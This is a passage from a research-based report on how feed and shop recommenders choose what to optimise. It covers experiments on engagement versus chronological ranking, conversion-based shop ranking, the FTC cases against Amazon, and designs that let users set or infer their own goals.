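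The side effect might be smaller on a real platform, which could choose from thousands of tweets. About half of the twenty tweets in the study were there because Twitter had predicted engagement with them, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. But nobody used the new feed, so the study couldn't test whether people would have kept coming back to it.

People use chronological feeds less. In the 2020 experiment, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group viewed about 38% fewer posts a day. Several platforms at the workshop reported similar declines that lasted for months or years. Fortune (2023) reported that the people who left Facebook and Instagram spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites.

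The lost use may not all have been compulsive. Ranking saves people from scrolling past things that don't interest them, and users in the study by Milli and colleagues slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. The case against engagement ranking is stronger for politics than for the feed as a whole. But time spent can't settle whether the lost use was compulsive, as the model of chips and salad showed.

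### Attitudes

A feed can be angrier than its readers would like without changing what they think. Political scientists have focused on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. They often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer".

The large experiments that Meta ran with academics in 2020 found no effect on polarisation. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, three months of chronological feeds did not significantly change polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that reducing content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims. Removing reshared posts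 did not reduce polarisation either.

Cunningham and colleagues report that this is typical, with changes to ranking usually moving broad measures such as polarisation and well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. By the standard formula, a simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A null result from a few hundred people is therefore weak evidence that a ranking change has no effect, but a null result from tens of thousands rules out large average effects over the period of the experiment.

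Gauthier and colleagues found an effect by testing switching the algorithm on as well as off. The Meta experiment had only switched it off. They could test both because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in 2023, and 24% of the participants were already using the chronological one. The researchers paid people to use one feed or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

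Switching the algorithmic feed off did not change people's political attitudes, as in the Meta experiments, but switching it on made their views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Neither switch affected party allegiance, affective polarisation or well-being.

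The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the algorithm changing whom people follow. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already found through it, so it still influenced their chronological feeds. The data on followed accounts support this explanation. But the people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, and may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but this adjustment can't rule out differences in personality. The conservative direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023.

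Other researchers have changed the content of the algorithmic feed instead of replacing it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension showed people either more or fewer of them. This shifted feelings toward the other party by just over 2 points on the 100-point thermometer. The experiment is the clearest evidence that hostile posts, and not just social media in general, affect how people feel about their opponents. The Decoder reported that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, but Milli and colleagues describe the experiment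 as finding no drop in liking and sharing.

### Five alternative rankings

The largest independent test so far lasted six months and covered Facebook, Reddit and X. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report results for 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension either left their feeds alone or applied one of five new rankings, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

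- The first raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage.
- The third added posts that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
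- The fifth inserted news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the new rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD, including a fall of about 1.5 points in the thermometer gap between the parties. People felt a little warmer toward the other side and a little cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point fall to the long-term rise in American polarisation, about 0.6 points a year, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of that rise. Individually, the second and fifth rankings had statistically significant effects of 0.042 and 0.044 SD.

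The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and the effect on polarisation was significant only at the 5% level, so chance could have produced it. It is still worth taking seriously, because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction (though they share a control group) and the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

The effects on use were small. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. X's ranking was therefore not the best possible one for time spent, since outsiders improved on it with a browser extension. This suggests that a platform may be able to reduce hostility without losing use, at least when its current ranking is some way from the best one for time spent.

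But users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Most of this came from the rankings that added news or posts that defied stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and the researchers suggest that these may have displaced posts people valued. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or on knowledge of the news. The news ranking did well on polarisation but badly on experience, so an objective can be good for society even if users don't enjoy the results.

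### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried a new objective on all its users. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The feed would give more prominence to posts likely to start exchanges between people, especially through comments and shares, and less to posts that people only read or watched. It would still optimise predicted engagement, but with more weight on the kinds that involve other people.

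Internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues collected show that the change had little effect on what users reported. In a 2018 test against a group that kept the old ranking, MSI increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. If 20% of users had given that rating before, about 20.1% would have given it afterwards. In a 2019 document, the effects on users' satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who were important to them were barely significant or not significant. The last result is the most telling, because the change was meant to bring people closer to those who mattered to them.

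Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about their general well-being and found no difference between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the two groups were of equal size, a survey that large would probably have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. MSI therefore had no noticeable effect on the average user's well-being in its first months.

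Facebook's leaked analyses found that the most engaging posts about politics and health tended to be of low quality. A comment shows that people interacted, but not whether the interaction was friendly. In 2021, Facebook partly reversed its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) objective by ignoring predicted comments and shares on political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also said they ranked political and health content differently from other content.

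Platforms have had more success with narrower goals. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, although general well-being did not change. One company at the workshop said that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising general well-being was very difficult. Health, money and relationships also affect well-being, so the effect of changing one app's ranking is hard to detect.

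### What happens when everyone's feed changes

Nearly all of these experiments change some users' feeds and leave the rest of the platform as it was. They measure how seeing different posts affects a person, but not what would happen if everyone's feed changed, because the ranking also affects which posts people write.

Suppose 10% of new posts would be hostile on a platform with a chronological feed. After years of engagement ranking, publishers have learned that hostility spreads, and 15% of new posts are hostile. The ranking then raises the hostile share of what an ordinary user sees to 20%. Researchers who move a few people to a chronological feed will find that 15% of its posts are hostile and report a difference of 5 percentage points. The full effect of engagement ranking is 10 points, but the experiment misses half of it because publishers' adaptation affects both groups. The same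 problem applies to every experiment of this kind, including Facebook's test of MSI, in which users who kept the old ranking still saw posts by publishers who were adapting to the new one.

Publishers seem to adapt to changes in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues note that many report being sensitive to them, in ways that experiments on individual users miss. Stray and colleagues expect their own rankings to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them. Politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructively, and less polarised users would share less polarising posts. They also could not change feeds in mobile apps, where most people use social media. It is reasonable to expect a larger effect, but they didn't measure it.

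People's past use of ranked feeds matters as well. Most participants in the Meta experiments had used them for years, and had chosen friends and pages partly from what those feeds showed them. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that three months without the algorithm would not undo that. The researchers also point to experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether. In one from 2018, doing so reduced political polarisation, which suggests that exposure to the platform can affect attitudes even where switching off the ranking does not. But leaving Facebook removes much more than its ranking, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect was due to ranking.

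An average close to zero can also hide larger effects on a few people. Diet videos that are harmless to most viewers may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, and an average change of 1% could be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. Several platforms at the workshop said they often saw large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, while others found that most changes affected everyone about equally.

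A null result in these experiments is still not evidence of harm. The effects they miss could be large or small, and some could be good, for example if ranking also rewards publishers for work that people find interesting. Measuring those effects would take an experiment that changed the ranking for whole communities at once, including the people who write the posts. Outside researchers with a browser extension can't do that, and the long-running platform experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe measured only the effects on viewers.

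## What goes wrong when a shop optimises for the sale?

Someone who pays for a product gives better evidence of wanting it than someone who clicks on a post. Online shops can therefore rank by conversion, here meaning a completed purchase, which is a proxy most social feeds lack. This avoids some of the problems of ranking by clicks, but a purchase can still leave the buyer no better off.

### From impression to order

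A purchase usually takes four steps. The shop displays a product (an impression), and the customer clicks on it, puts it in the basket and submits the order. Customers drop out at every step, so the chance that an impression leads to an order is a product of three probabilities:

P(order) = P(click) × P(basket, given a click) × P(order, given a basket)

Suppose 10% of people who see a striking lamp click on it, 10% of those put it in the basket, and 30% of those order it. That is 0.3 orders per 100 impressions. A plainer lamp gets clicks from only 5%, but 30% of those put it in the basket and half of those order it, which is 0.75 orders per 100 impressions. The striking lamp ranks first if the ranker is trained on clicks, but below the plainer one if it is trained on orders.

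Engineers can train a ranker for any step in the same way, changing only what counts as a success. They label past impressions as successes or failures, then fit a model that predicts success from the product's price, ratings, past sales and so on. They usually count clicks as successes because there are far more of them to learn from.

In *Clicks Versus Conversion*, Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025) compared the options in a live test at Digitec Galaxus, the Swiss online retailer where all three work. The test covered the part of the product page that suggests up to 16 similar items. This system finds products that customers tend to look at in the same visit, removes any that are unavailable, then scores and sorts the rest. The researchers trained three scoring models, each on three million impressions from early 2025. For twelve days that spring, the shop divided visitors into four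 groups. Three groups each saw a different model's ranking, and the fourth saw a baseline sorted by browsing similarity alone. Each group had about 1.8 million displays.

| Model trained on | Main inputs, apart from browsing similarity | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Ratings, traffic to the product, appearance | No significant rise in clicks |
| Baskets | Appearance, whether the customer had seen the item before, sales | Significant rise in baskets, orders and sales value |
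| Orders | Whether the customer had seen the item before, sales, appearance | The same, with slightly fewer clicks |

For a shop that wants revenue, clicks are a poor substitute for orders. The order model increased the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as the click model. The exact ratio means little because the click model's effect was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two models was significant. The order model also led customers to products new to them about as often as the click model did. The test covers one company and less than two weeks, though Weiss and colleagues report that earlier tests in the same shops gave similar results.

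The training data also limited the order model, because it included only displays in which at least one item led to an order. The model could learn which of several lamps a buyer chooses, but not when buying nothing was the better choice.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

One of the order model's most useful inputs was whether the customer had already seen the item, because people often go back to a product they are considering. But many of them would have found it again without the recommender. The test tracked purchases of items that customers had clicked in the recommender, so part of the gain may be sales that would otherwise have come through the search box.

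Suppose 8 of every 100 visitors who see a recommended kettle buy it, and 6 of them would have bought it anyway. The conversion rate is 8%, but the recommendation causes only 2 sales. If 5 of every 100 visitors who see a recommended teapot buy it, and only 1 would have bought it anyway, that recommendation causes 4 sales. A ranker that predicts orders still puts the kettle first, because more of the visitors who see it buy it.

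In the kettle example, three-quarters of the sales would have happened anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated that at least 75% of clicks on Amazon's recommendations would probably have happened without them. Using nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people, they found more than 4,000 products that suddenly drew a surge of visitors while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed level. Any increase in clicks from the surging page to the recommended products was probably caused by the recommendation, because interest in those products had not otherwise changed.

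The study measured clicks, not sales, and products that attract sudden surges may not be typical. A shop can measure the effect of recommendations on sales more directly with a holdout experiment that compares total purchases with and without them.

Giving a recommendation too much credit for a sale is mainly a problem for the shop. A customer who already wanted a kettle may even save a little time when the shop recommends it. Customers also lose something, though less visibly, because the kettle takes up space that could have gone to something useful they wouldn't have found themselves.

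### Returns, regret and pressure

A shop normally records a conversion when the customer submits the order, before they have used the product. Suppose one jacket gets 100 orders and 30 returns, while another gets 80 orders and 5 returns. Customers keep 70 of the first and 75 of the second, but a model trained on orders ranks the first higher. Shops can correct for this by waiting a few weeks and counting only the orders customers keep. They can't easily correct for regret, because many people keep a disappointing product when returning it is too much trouble.

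Lower return rates can also be a sign that a recommender is suggesting suitable products. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) describes a two-year experiment with 9 million customers of Wayfair, an American furniture retailer that employs Zuber. Some customers saw products ranked according to their browsing history, while the others all saw the same bestseller list. Those with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Personalised ranking therefore seems to have helped customers find products that suited them better, rather than merely leading them to buy more.

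Pressure is harder to detect. A shop might write "only 2 left" beside a product, or show a countdown to the end of a discount. A true message helps a customer who wants the product and would otherwise have missed it, but a false one may rush someone into a purchase they would have decided against the next day. A test of the message counts both purchases as conversions, so the result doesn't show whether the message helped customers or rushed them.

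Measuring only the additional sales doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Someone who buys only because of pressure would not have bought the product otherwise, so the whole sale counts as an effect of the message. Such a purchase resembles the second phase of a session in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, when people keep watching although they would rather stop. Returns reveal some of these purchases, but only if customers can easily send the product back.

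### The seller's margin and paid placement

A shop that can predict orders can rank products by expected profit, which is the chance of an order multiplied by the profit from it. If a customer has a 5% chance of buying a suitable vacuum cleaner that earns the shop $10, showing it earns the shop an average of $0.50. Showing a less suitable one with a 3% chance and a $25 profit earns an average of $0.75, so the shop makes more by recommending that one first. Paid placement has a similar effect, but the extra money comes from the seller, and the shop may earn it without a sale.

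The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, brought an antitrust suit against Amazon in 2023, joined by a group of states. The FTC alleges that Amazon filled its search results with advertisements that displaced more relevant products and steered shoppers toward more expensive ones. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon's staff called irrelevant advertisements "defects", and the founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because they were so profitable. The complaint quotes executives acknowledging "harm to consumers".

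The FTC's allegations against Amazon involve a conflict between two commercial objectives, sales and advertising revenue. According to Digiday, the FTC claims Amazon engineers found that slightly fewer customers bought something in the short term when advertisements were prominent. The FTC also alleges, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), that Amazon earned more from advertising than it lost by making shopping worse. If that is right, a ranking that maximised sales would have shown fewer of these advertisements. Conversion is an imperfect guide to what customers want, but it was apparently a better one here than advertising revenue.

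The FTC also says in its complaint that shoppers are 46 times more likely to click on advertised products than on others, but this is weaker evidence. Advertised products tend to appear in prominent places, and people click more on whatever is near the top of a list, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the difference is due to the placement being paid for.

Amazon says its search advertisements help shoppers discover new products that established bestsellers would otherwise crowd out. The court has not yet decided the 2023 case. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the two sides answered each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, and that a judge in Seattle is due to try the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. That date is not certain. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a California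 case should postpone the trial. The recent filings focus on Amazon's rules about sellers' prices, so the trial may settle little about its search results.

The FTC and 22 states brought a separate suit on 31 August 2026 over Amazon's prices for search advertisements. They allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360, *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*). In November they revealed further allegations, including that Amazon had raised some advertising prices by up to 250% (Law360, *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*).

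According to Amazon, sellers in its advertising auction bid the most they would pay for a click. For each search, the system removes the less relevant advertisements, which can cut hundreds of thousands to under a thousand, then ranks the rest by a mixture of relevance and bid. Amazon also sets a "soft reserve", its estimate of what the advertising slot is worth. Suppose a seller wins with a bid of $3 when $1 would have beaten the next advertisement. In an ordinary second-price auction the seller pays $1, but with a soft reserve of $2 the seller pays $2. If the winning bid is $1.50, which is below the reserve, the seller pays the full $1.50.

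Amazon denies overcharging anyone. It says no advertiser pays more than its bid, the average cost of a click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, and the FTC has no evidence of higher prices for shoppers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in a statement that the costs were largely passed on to consumers (quoted in Picchi, *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon over alleged secret ad surcharge scheme*).

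Amazon also says that about 92% of the search advertisements it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid, and that shoppers are 58% more likely to see advertisements for products they would consider than if it ranked by bid alone. Both figures compare ways of choosing advertisements, so they don't test the 2023 suit's complaint that the advertisements push aside better unpaid results. To answer that complaint, Amazon would have to compare what shoppers buy, keep and return when they see the advertisements and when they don't.

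### Do shoppers gain overall?

A shop can give some weight to its own profit and still serve customers better than a bestseller list would. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly and colleagues study a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer introduced personalised rankings. Customers who saw them searched more and bought more than those who saw a uniform ranking by sales. The researchers used a model of how people search to infer what the retailer's algorithm optimised for. It favoured profitable products, but personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most people would pay for a product and what they actually pay.

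Greminger (2022) also finds that the interests of shops and shoppers overlap. In that model, moving a product up the list increases its sales more if it is cheaper. A good ranking can therefore raise both revenue and consumer welfare by helping more people find something worth buying. Rankings designed to maximise revenue left consumer welfare only slightly lower than rankings designed to maximise it.

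These results are good evidence against the idea that commercial rankings generally work against customers. But the estimates of surplus assume that people's choices show what products are worth to them. If a customer buys under pressure and regrets it, such a model will normally count the purchase as a gain. The Wayfair experiment is a useful check because its evidence on returns doesn't depend on that assumption, and it also favoured personalisation.

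Personalised rankings can also lead sellers to raise prices. Kaye modelled hotel bookings and found that they raised consumer surplus by 2.3% of total booking revenue if prices stayed the same. Once hotels adjusted their prices, consumers were worse off than without personalisation by 5% of booking revenue, or about $2 billion in 2013. Hotels sold 4.5% fewer bookings but made 4.9% more profit. They could probably charge more because the rankings showed each hotel mainly to people who especially wanted it.

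An experiment that personalises rankings for only some customers wouldn't detect this effect if all customers pay the same prices, much as the feed experiments don't measure how publishers adapt. Kaye's result shows that a gain for customers in an experiment could disappear when sellers respond. It comes from a simulation of one market, so it doesn't show that personalisation usually raises prices.

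### When a sale is good evidence

A purchase is most informative when the buyer already knows what the product is like. Someone who orders the same coffee for the fifth time has tried it four times and decided it is worth the money. Repeat payments are weaker evidence of satisfaction with cigarettes or gambling, where people may keep paying for something they want to give up, and almost no evidence when a subscription renews because the customer forgot about it. They also don't help much in judging a mattress, because even a delighted customer may not buy another for ten years.

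A first purchase is more informative when the customer has had time to think. If a customer compares several washing machines over a week before choosing one, the order probably reflects a considered judgement. An order placed two minutes before a countdown ends is weaker evidence, even if both customers paid the same amount. Shops already record much of the data needed to tell these cases apart, such as how long the customer took and whether the page showed a pressure message.

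Free and easy returns also help, because keeping a product is then some evidence that the customer values it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that customers can often get their money back for a product, but not the time and fuel they spent on a trip to a disappointing restaurant. They propose that recommenders sometimes recommend nothing. One of their rules allows a recommendation only if the user is likely enough to end up with a net benefit. Another allows it only if the user's expected loss compared with the best alternative is small.

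Suppose a restaurant across town is worth 8 to someone, minus 5 for the trip, for a net benefit of 3. A nearby café is worth 5, minus 1 for the trip, for a net benefit of 4. Recommending the restaurant passes a test that requires only a net benefit, but a person who follows the recommendation ends up 1 worse off than if they had gone to the café. A booking system that counts conversions would record a success. The rules are harder to apply in practice because the recommender has to estimate what people would have chosen without it. Uğurel and Yabe study the rules with simulated travellers.

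An application on a job board is even weaker evidence than a sale that a recommendation was good. Applying takes the applicant time, and neither the applicant nor the employer gains much unless it leads to a job that suits them both.

### Shopping in chat assistants

A chat assistant may replace a page of products with two or three suggestions and an explanation of each. This saves the customer work, but with fewer alternatives in view, a slanted ranking is harder to notice.

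When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee for each completed sale. It said that it ranked products by relevance to the user and that the fee did not affect the results. When several merchants sold the same product, however, it considered whether they offered checkout inside ChatGPT, along with price, availability and quality. On that description, signing up for the service could help a merchant win a sale over others selling the same product.

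In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It said they would be labelled, would appear separately from the answers and would not influence them. That policy prevents the most direct kind of slant, in which an advertiser pays to change the advice itself, but an advertisement could still draw the customer away from better advice just above it. This is close to what the FTC alleges about Amazon's search results.

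Fees can still influence a company's other decisions when they are left out of the ranking formula. If engineers choose between two versions of an assistant partly by how many purchases each produces, they will tend to launch the one that sells more, even if neither uses information about who pays fees.

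## What separates goal-directed from goal-open designs?

Goal-directed and goal-open designs differ in who decides what counts as success and who can change that decision later. In a goal-directed system, the operator chooses the outcome before the user arrives. A feed that ranks posts by predicted replies and a shop that ranks products by predicted orders are both goal-directed, though they optimise for different outcomes. A goal-open system leaves the outcome for the user to set, revise or discover. These labels are not standard in the research literature.

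A goal-directed design can be good. An app for learner drivers is designed to get everyone through the theory test, and people install it for that reason. An operator may also fix a goal to protect others, for example by demoting abusive posts even for readers who enjoy them. The design becomes a problem when the operator and the user want different outcomes and the user can't change the operator's goal.

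In this report, "goal-directed" describes a system. Consumer researchers use the term for a person's state of mind, to distinguish shoppers who know what they want from those who browse. A goal-directed shop can steer someone who wants a particular kettle to a more expensive one, and someone with no plans at all can browse a goal-open site.

### Learning guitar on a video site

Suppose someone opens a video site to learn one song on the guitar for a friend's wedding. A good lesson takes eight minutes, after which the learner closes the site and practises. A clip of a famous solo leads to more clips and keeps the same person watching for forty minutes. A site that maximises watch time therefore has an incentive to put the solos first.

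The site would still be goal-directed if the operator chose a worthier outcome. For example, the operator could decide that learners should finish courses, and then rank videos by how likely they are to get someone through thirty beginner lessons. That would help many people, but this learner needs to learn four chords before the wedding and doesn't need scales.

A goal-open site would rank videos by how much they help the learner with the song. If the learner wanted to take up blues after the wedding, or to give up playing and just watch other people's solos, the ranking would change to match. Watching solos for forty minutes would then be a success, because it is what the person came for.

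A site can leave the goal open by letting users state it, in settings or in words. It can also treat the goal as unknown and try to infer it. Or it can pursue no particular outcome and keep offering new things, so that people discover new goals.

### Few people change their settings

Few people use the controls that platforms already offer, but an internal Meta document from 2021 suggests that the rest are not all satisfied. The document, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, compares two versions of a control that hides the number of likes on posts. When people had to switch it on, 0.72% hid their like counts. When the app hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

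If the two groups were alike, about a third of people keep whichever setting the company picks. The figures also imply that 65% of people turned the counts back on when the app hid them, so most people will change a setting if they notice it and care about it. Low use of a control is therefore poor evidence that people have no preference, and this low use gives whoever chooses the default a great deal of influence.

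Platforms can get more people to use controls by introducing them at sign-up, prompting people at certain points in a session, or showing the controls on every post. One company at the workshop increased use as much as tenfold. But if only 0.5% of people use a control, a tenfold increase would still bring that to only 5%.

A rarely used control can also help people who never touch it. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict who would dismiss a post with the small "X" in its corner, and used the predictions in its ranking. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. This was still a goal-directed design, if a better-informed one, because Facebook decided how heavily to weight a predicted dismissal.

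### The effort of steering by behaviour

People who ignore the controls can still influence a feed by what they watch and skip. Shirali uses the model of the distracted music listener to measure how hard this is. The measure, called the "burden of alignment", is how many recommendations ahead a user has to plan before steering the algorithm becomes worthwhile.

Suppose a guitar lesson is worth 10 to a learner and a clip of a solo is worth 8. The site shows clips by default because they keep users engaged for longer and many other users prefer them. A learner who accepts the clips gets 8 at every step. Refusing the first clip brings nothing at that step, but the site then switches to lessons, and the learner gets 10 at every later step. In the model, one refusal is enough to cause the switch because users who prefer clips never refuse them.

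Which is better depends on how much the learner cares about later steps. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the two totals are:

accepting clips = 8/(1 − γ)

refusing the first clip = 10γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali converts γ into a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here has to be longer than 5 steps. In general:

required horizon = value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

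If the clip is worth 9 instead of 8, the required horizon doubles to 10. Steering therefore requires the longest horizon when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative. Giving in also loses less value per video in that case, but the losses add up over a long session.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier. Suppose the learner watches an average of ten videos after accepting a clip and four after accepting a lesson, and tapping the button takes 0.2 units of effort. With the button, the learner can accept just under 40% of clips instead of refusing them all, and clips still produce less viewing time on average than lessons. A step with a clip and a tap then gives the learner about 0.4 × 8 − 0.2 = 3 instead of nothing, and the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

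The algorithm's recommendations also depend on other users' aims. If enough of them share the learner's aim, the algorithm shows lessons from the start, so only people whose aims are unusual for the site have to give anything up.

Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how every type of user behaves. Real users are less sure and real systems need more evidence, so the effort in practice is probably larger. Even when a user succeeds, only the algorithm's model of that user changes, and the algorithm still maximises viewing time.

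### Letting users set the weights

The experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* let users set the weights in the ranking formula. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues also used. Users moved a slider between −1 and 1 for each value, and a post's total score was the sum of its value scores, each multiplied by the slider position for that value. With tradition at 1 and personal security at 0.25, a post that scores 4 on security alone ties with one that scores 1 on tradition alone.

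The researchers tested whether people could tell that their choices had any effect. They took posts from each participant's own X feed and showed two unlabelled versions side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by values. In a first study with 141 people, the value-ranked feed used a single value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants identified this feed 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied by value, at 90% for caring and 62% for independence of action.

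In a second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed several. Some people with all 19 sliders found the choice overwhelming, while some with only a few wanted more.

So people can see a single preference at work in a feed, but a combination of preferences is much harder to recognise. Someone who can't see what a setting does has little reason to keep adjusting it. The experiments didn't test whether people liked the new feeds better or would keep using them. The researchers also paid participants to move the sliders, so the results don't show how many would do so unasked.

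### Prompts inside the feed

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) designed *Compass*, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos, to address the problem that people forget about their settings. A user writes down something to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts", and the extension turns this into a short description to compare with each video. While the user scrolls, it asks them whether a borderline video fits. If the user dislikes a video after watching several of the same kind, it may suggest a new preference.

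Compass can't alter YouTube's ranking, so it changes the feed in other ways. When fewer than 6% of the videos from the last 48 hours match something the user wants more of, it searches for such videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend similar ones. If that isn't enough, it adds matching videos to the feed directly. It also removes videos the user wants to avoid.

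Fifteen people tried it for ten days. Eight had the full version, and seven had one that let them state preferences on a separate page and press a button to realign the feed.

| Average per person | Full version | Separate page only |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching what they wanted more of | 49% | 20% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 59% | 21% |
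| Rating of their control over the feed | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The seven people with the separate page refined a preference once in total, and one forgot that the system existed. In the other group, most refinements happened in the feed itself. Together with the figures on like counts, this is fair evidence that people often leave controls unused because of where the controls are, rather than because they have no preferences to express.

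The share of matching videos is weaker evidence that people benefited, because the full version inserted such videos itself. Users of the full version also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how well the two versions kept out unwanted content. The participants were acquaintances of the researchers or people they had heard of by word of mouth, and each received $80, so a larger trial could easily give different numbers.

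Typing a request in ordinary words may be easier than finding the right slider, and it allows conditions, such as more caring posts but only about politics. Participants in a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues discussed an AI assistant for this purpose but doubted that people who rarely tap a button would write whole sentences. Meta has since introduced two controls of this kind. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", introduced in December 2025, shows people the topics it associates with them and lets them add or remove some. Since February 2026, Threads users have been able to say what they want more or less of in a public post beginning "Dear Algo", which changes their feed for three days.

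Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets people subscribe to feeds that other users have built, or build their own with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze. Barua and colleagues report that only a small fraction of users on such platforms ever build a feed, but the option also benefits those who don't, because one person's feed can serve thousands of subscribers.

### Inferring the goal

A system can learn what a person wants without waiting for instructions. In an assistance game, a framework developed by Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine starts with probabilities for what the goal might be and updates them from what the person says and does. Both receive the same payoff, so the machine has an incentive to learn the goal.

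Suppose a video site estimates a 60% chance that a visitor wants a guitar lesson and a 40% chance that they want a performance. The right video is worth 10 points to the visitor and the wrong one is worth nothing. Showing a lesson is worth 6 points on average. Asking first leads to the right video but annoys the visitor, which takes away 1 point, so asking is worth 9. If the chance that the visitor wanted a lesson were 95%, showing one straight away would be worth 9.5, and the site should not ask. A site that maximised watch time would ask only if asking increased watch time.

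The machine still needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to goals. If the assumption is that people always choose what they want, the machine can't distinguish a learner who keeps giving in to solos from one who wants solos. The designers no longer have to specify the user's goal, but they must specify how people fall short of their goals, which is no easier. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued in a 2019 essay, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, that researchers who study how to align AI with human values should work on recommenders because these systems already affect huge numbers of people and pursue engagement instead of what users value.

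Commercial systems use a simpler kind of inference. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo et al., 2024) describes a system tested on YouTube. A model estimates the probability of each of several intents for the current visit, using signals such as past viewing, session length, how much of each video the person has watched and the time of day. The system then fills the page from the top. For each slot, it multiplies a video's usual quality score by a term for how likely the video is to satisfy the visitor, given those probabilities. Before filling the next slot, it lowers the probability of the intent that the previous video matched, on the assumption that the visitor didn't want that video.

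Take the same visitor, and suppose that a video has a 50% chance of pleasing someone with the matching intent and no chance otherwise. All the videos have the same quality score. For the top slot, a lesson has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance of success and a performance 20%, so the lesson goes there. If the visitor didn't want it, the probability that they came for a lesson falls from 60% to 43%. A performance now has the better chance, 29% against 21%, and takes the second slot. Supposing that the visitor rejects that too brings the probability of a lesson back to 60%, so another lesson comes third. (The update formula printed in the paper cancels out under one of its own simplifying assumptions. These figures use the standard form of Bayes' rule, which behaves as the paper describes.)

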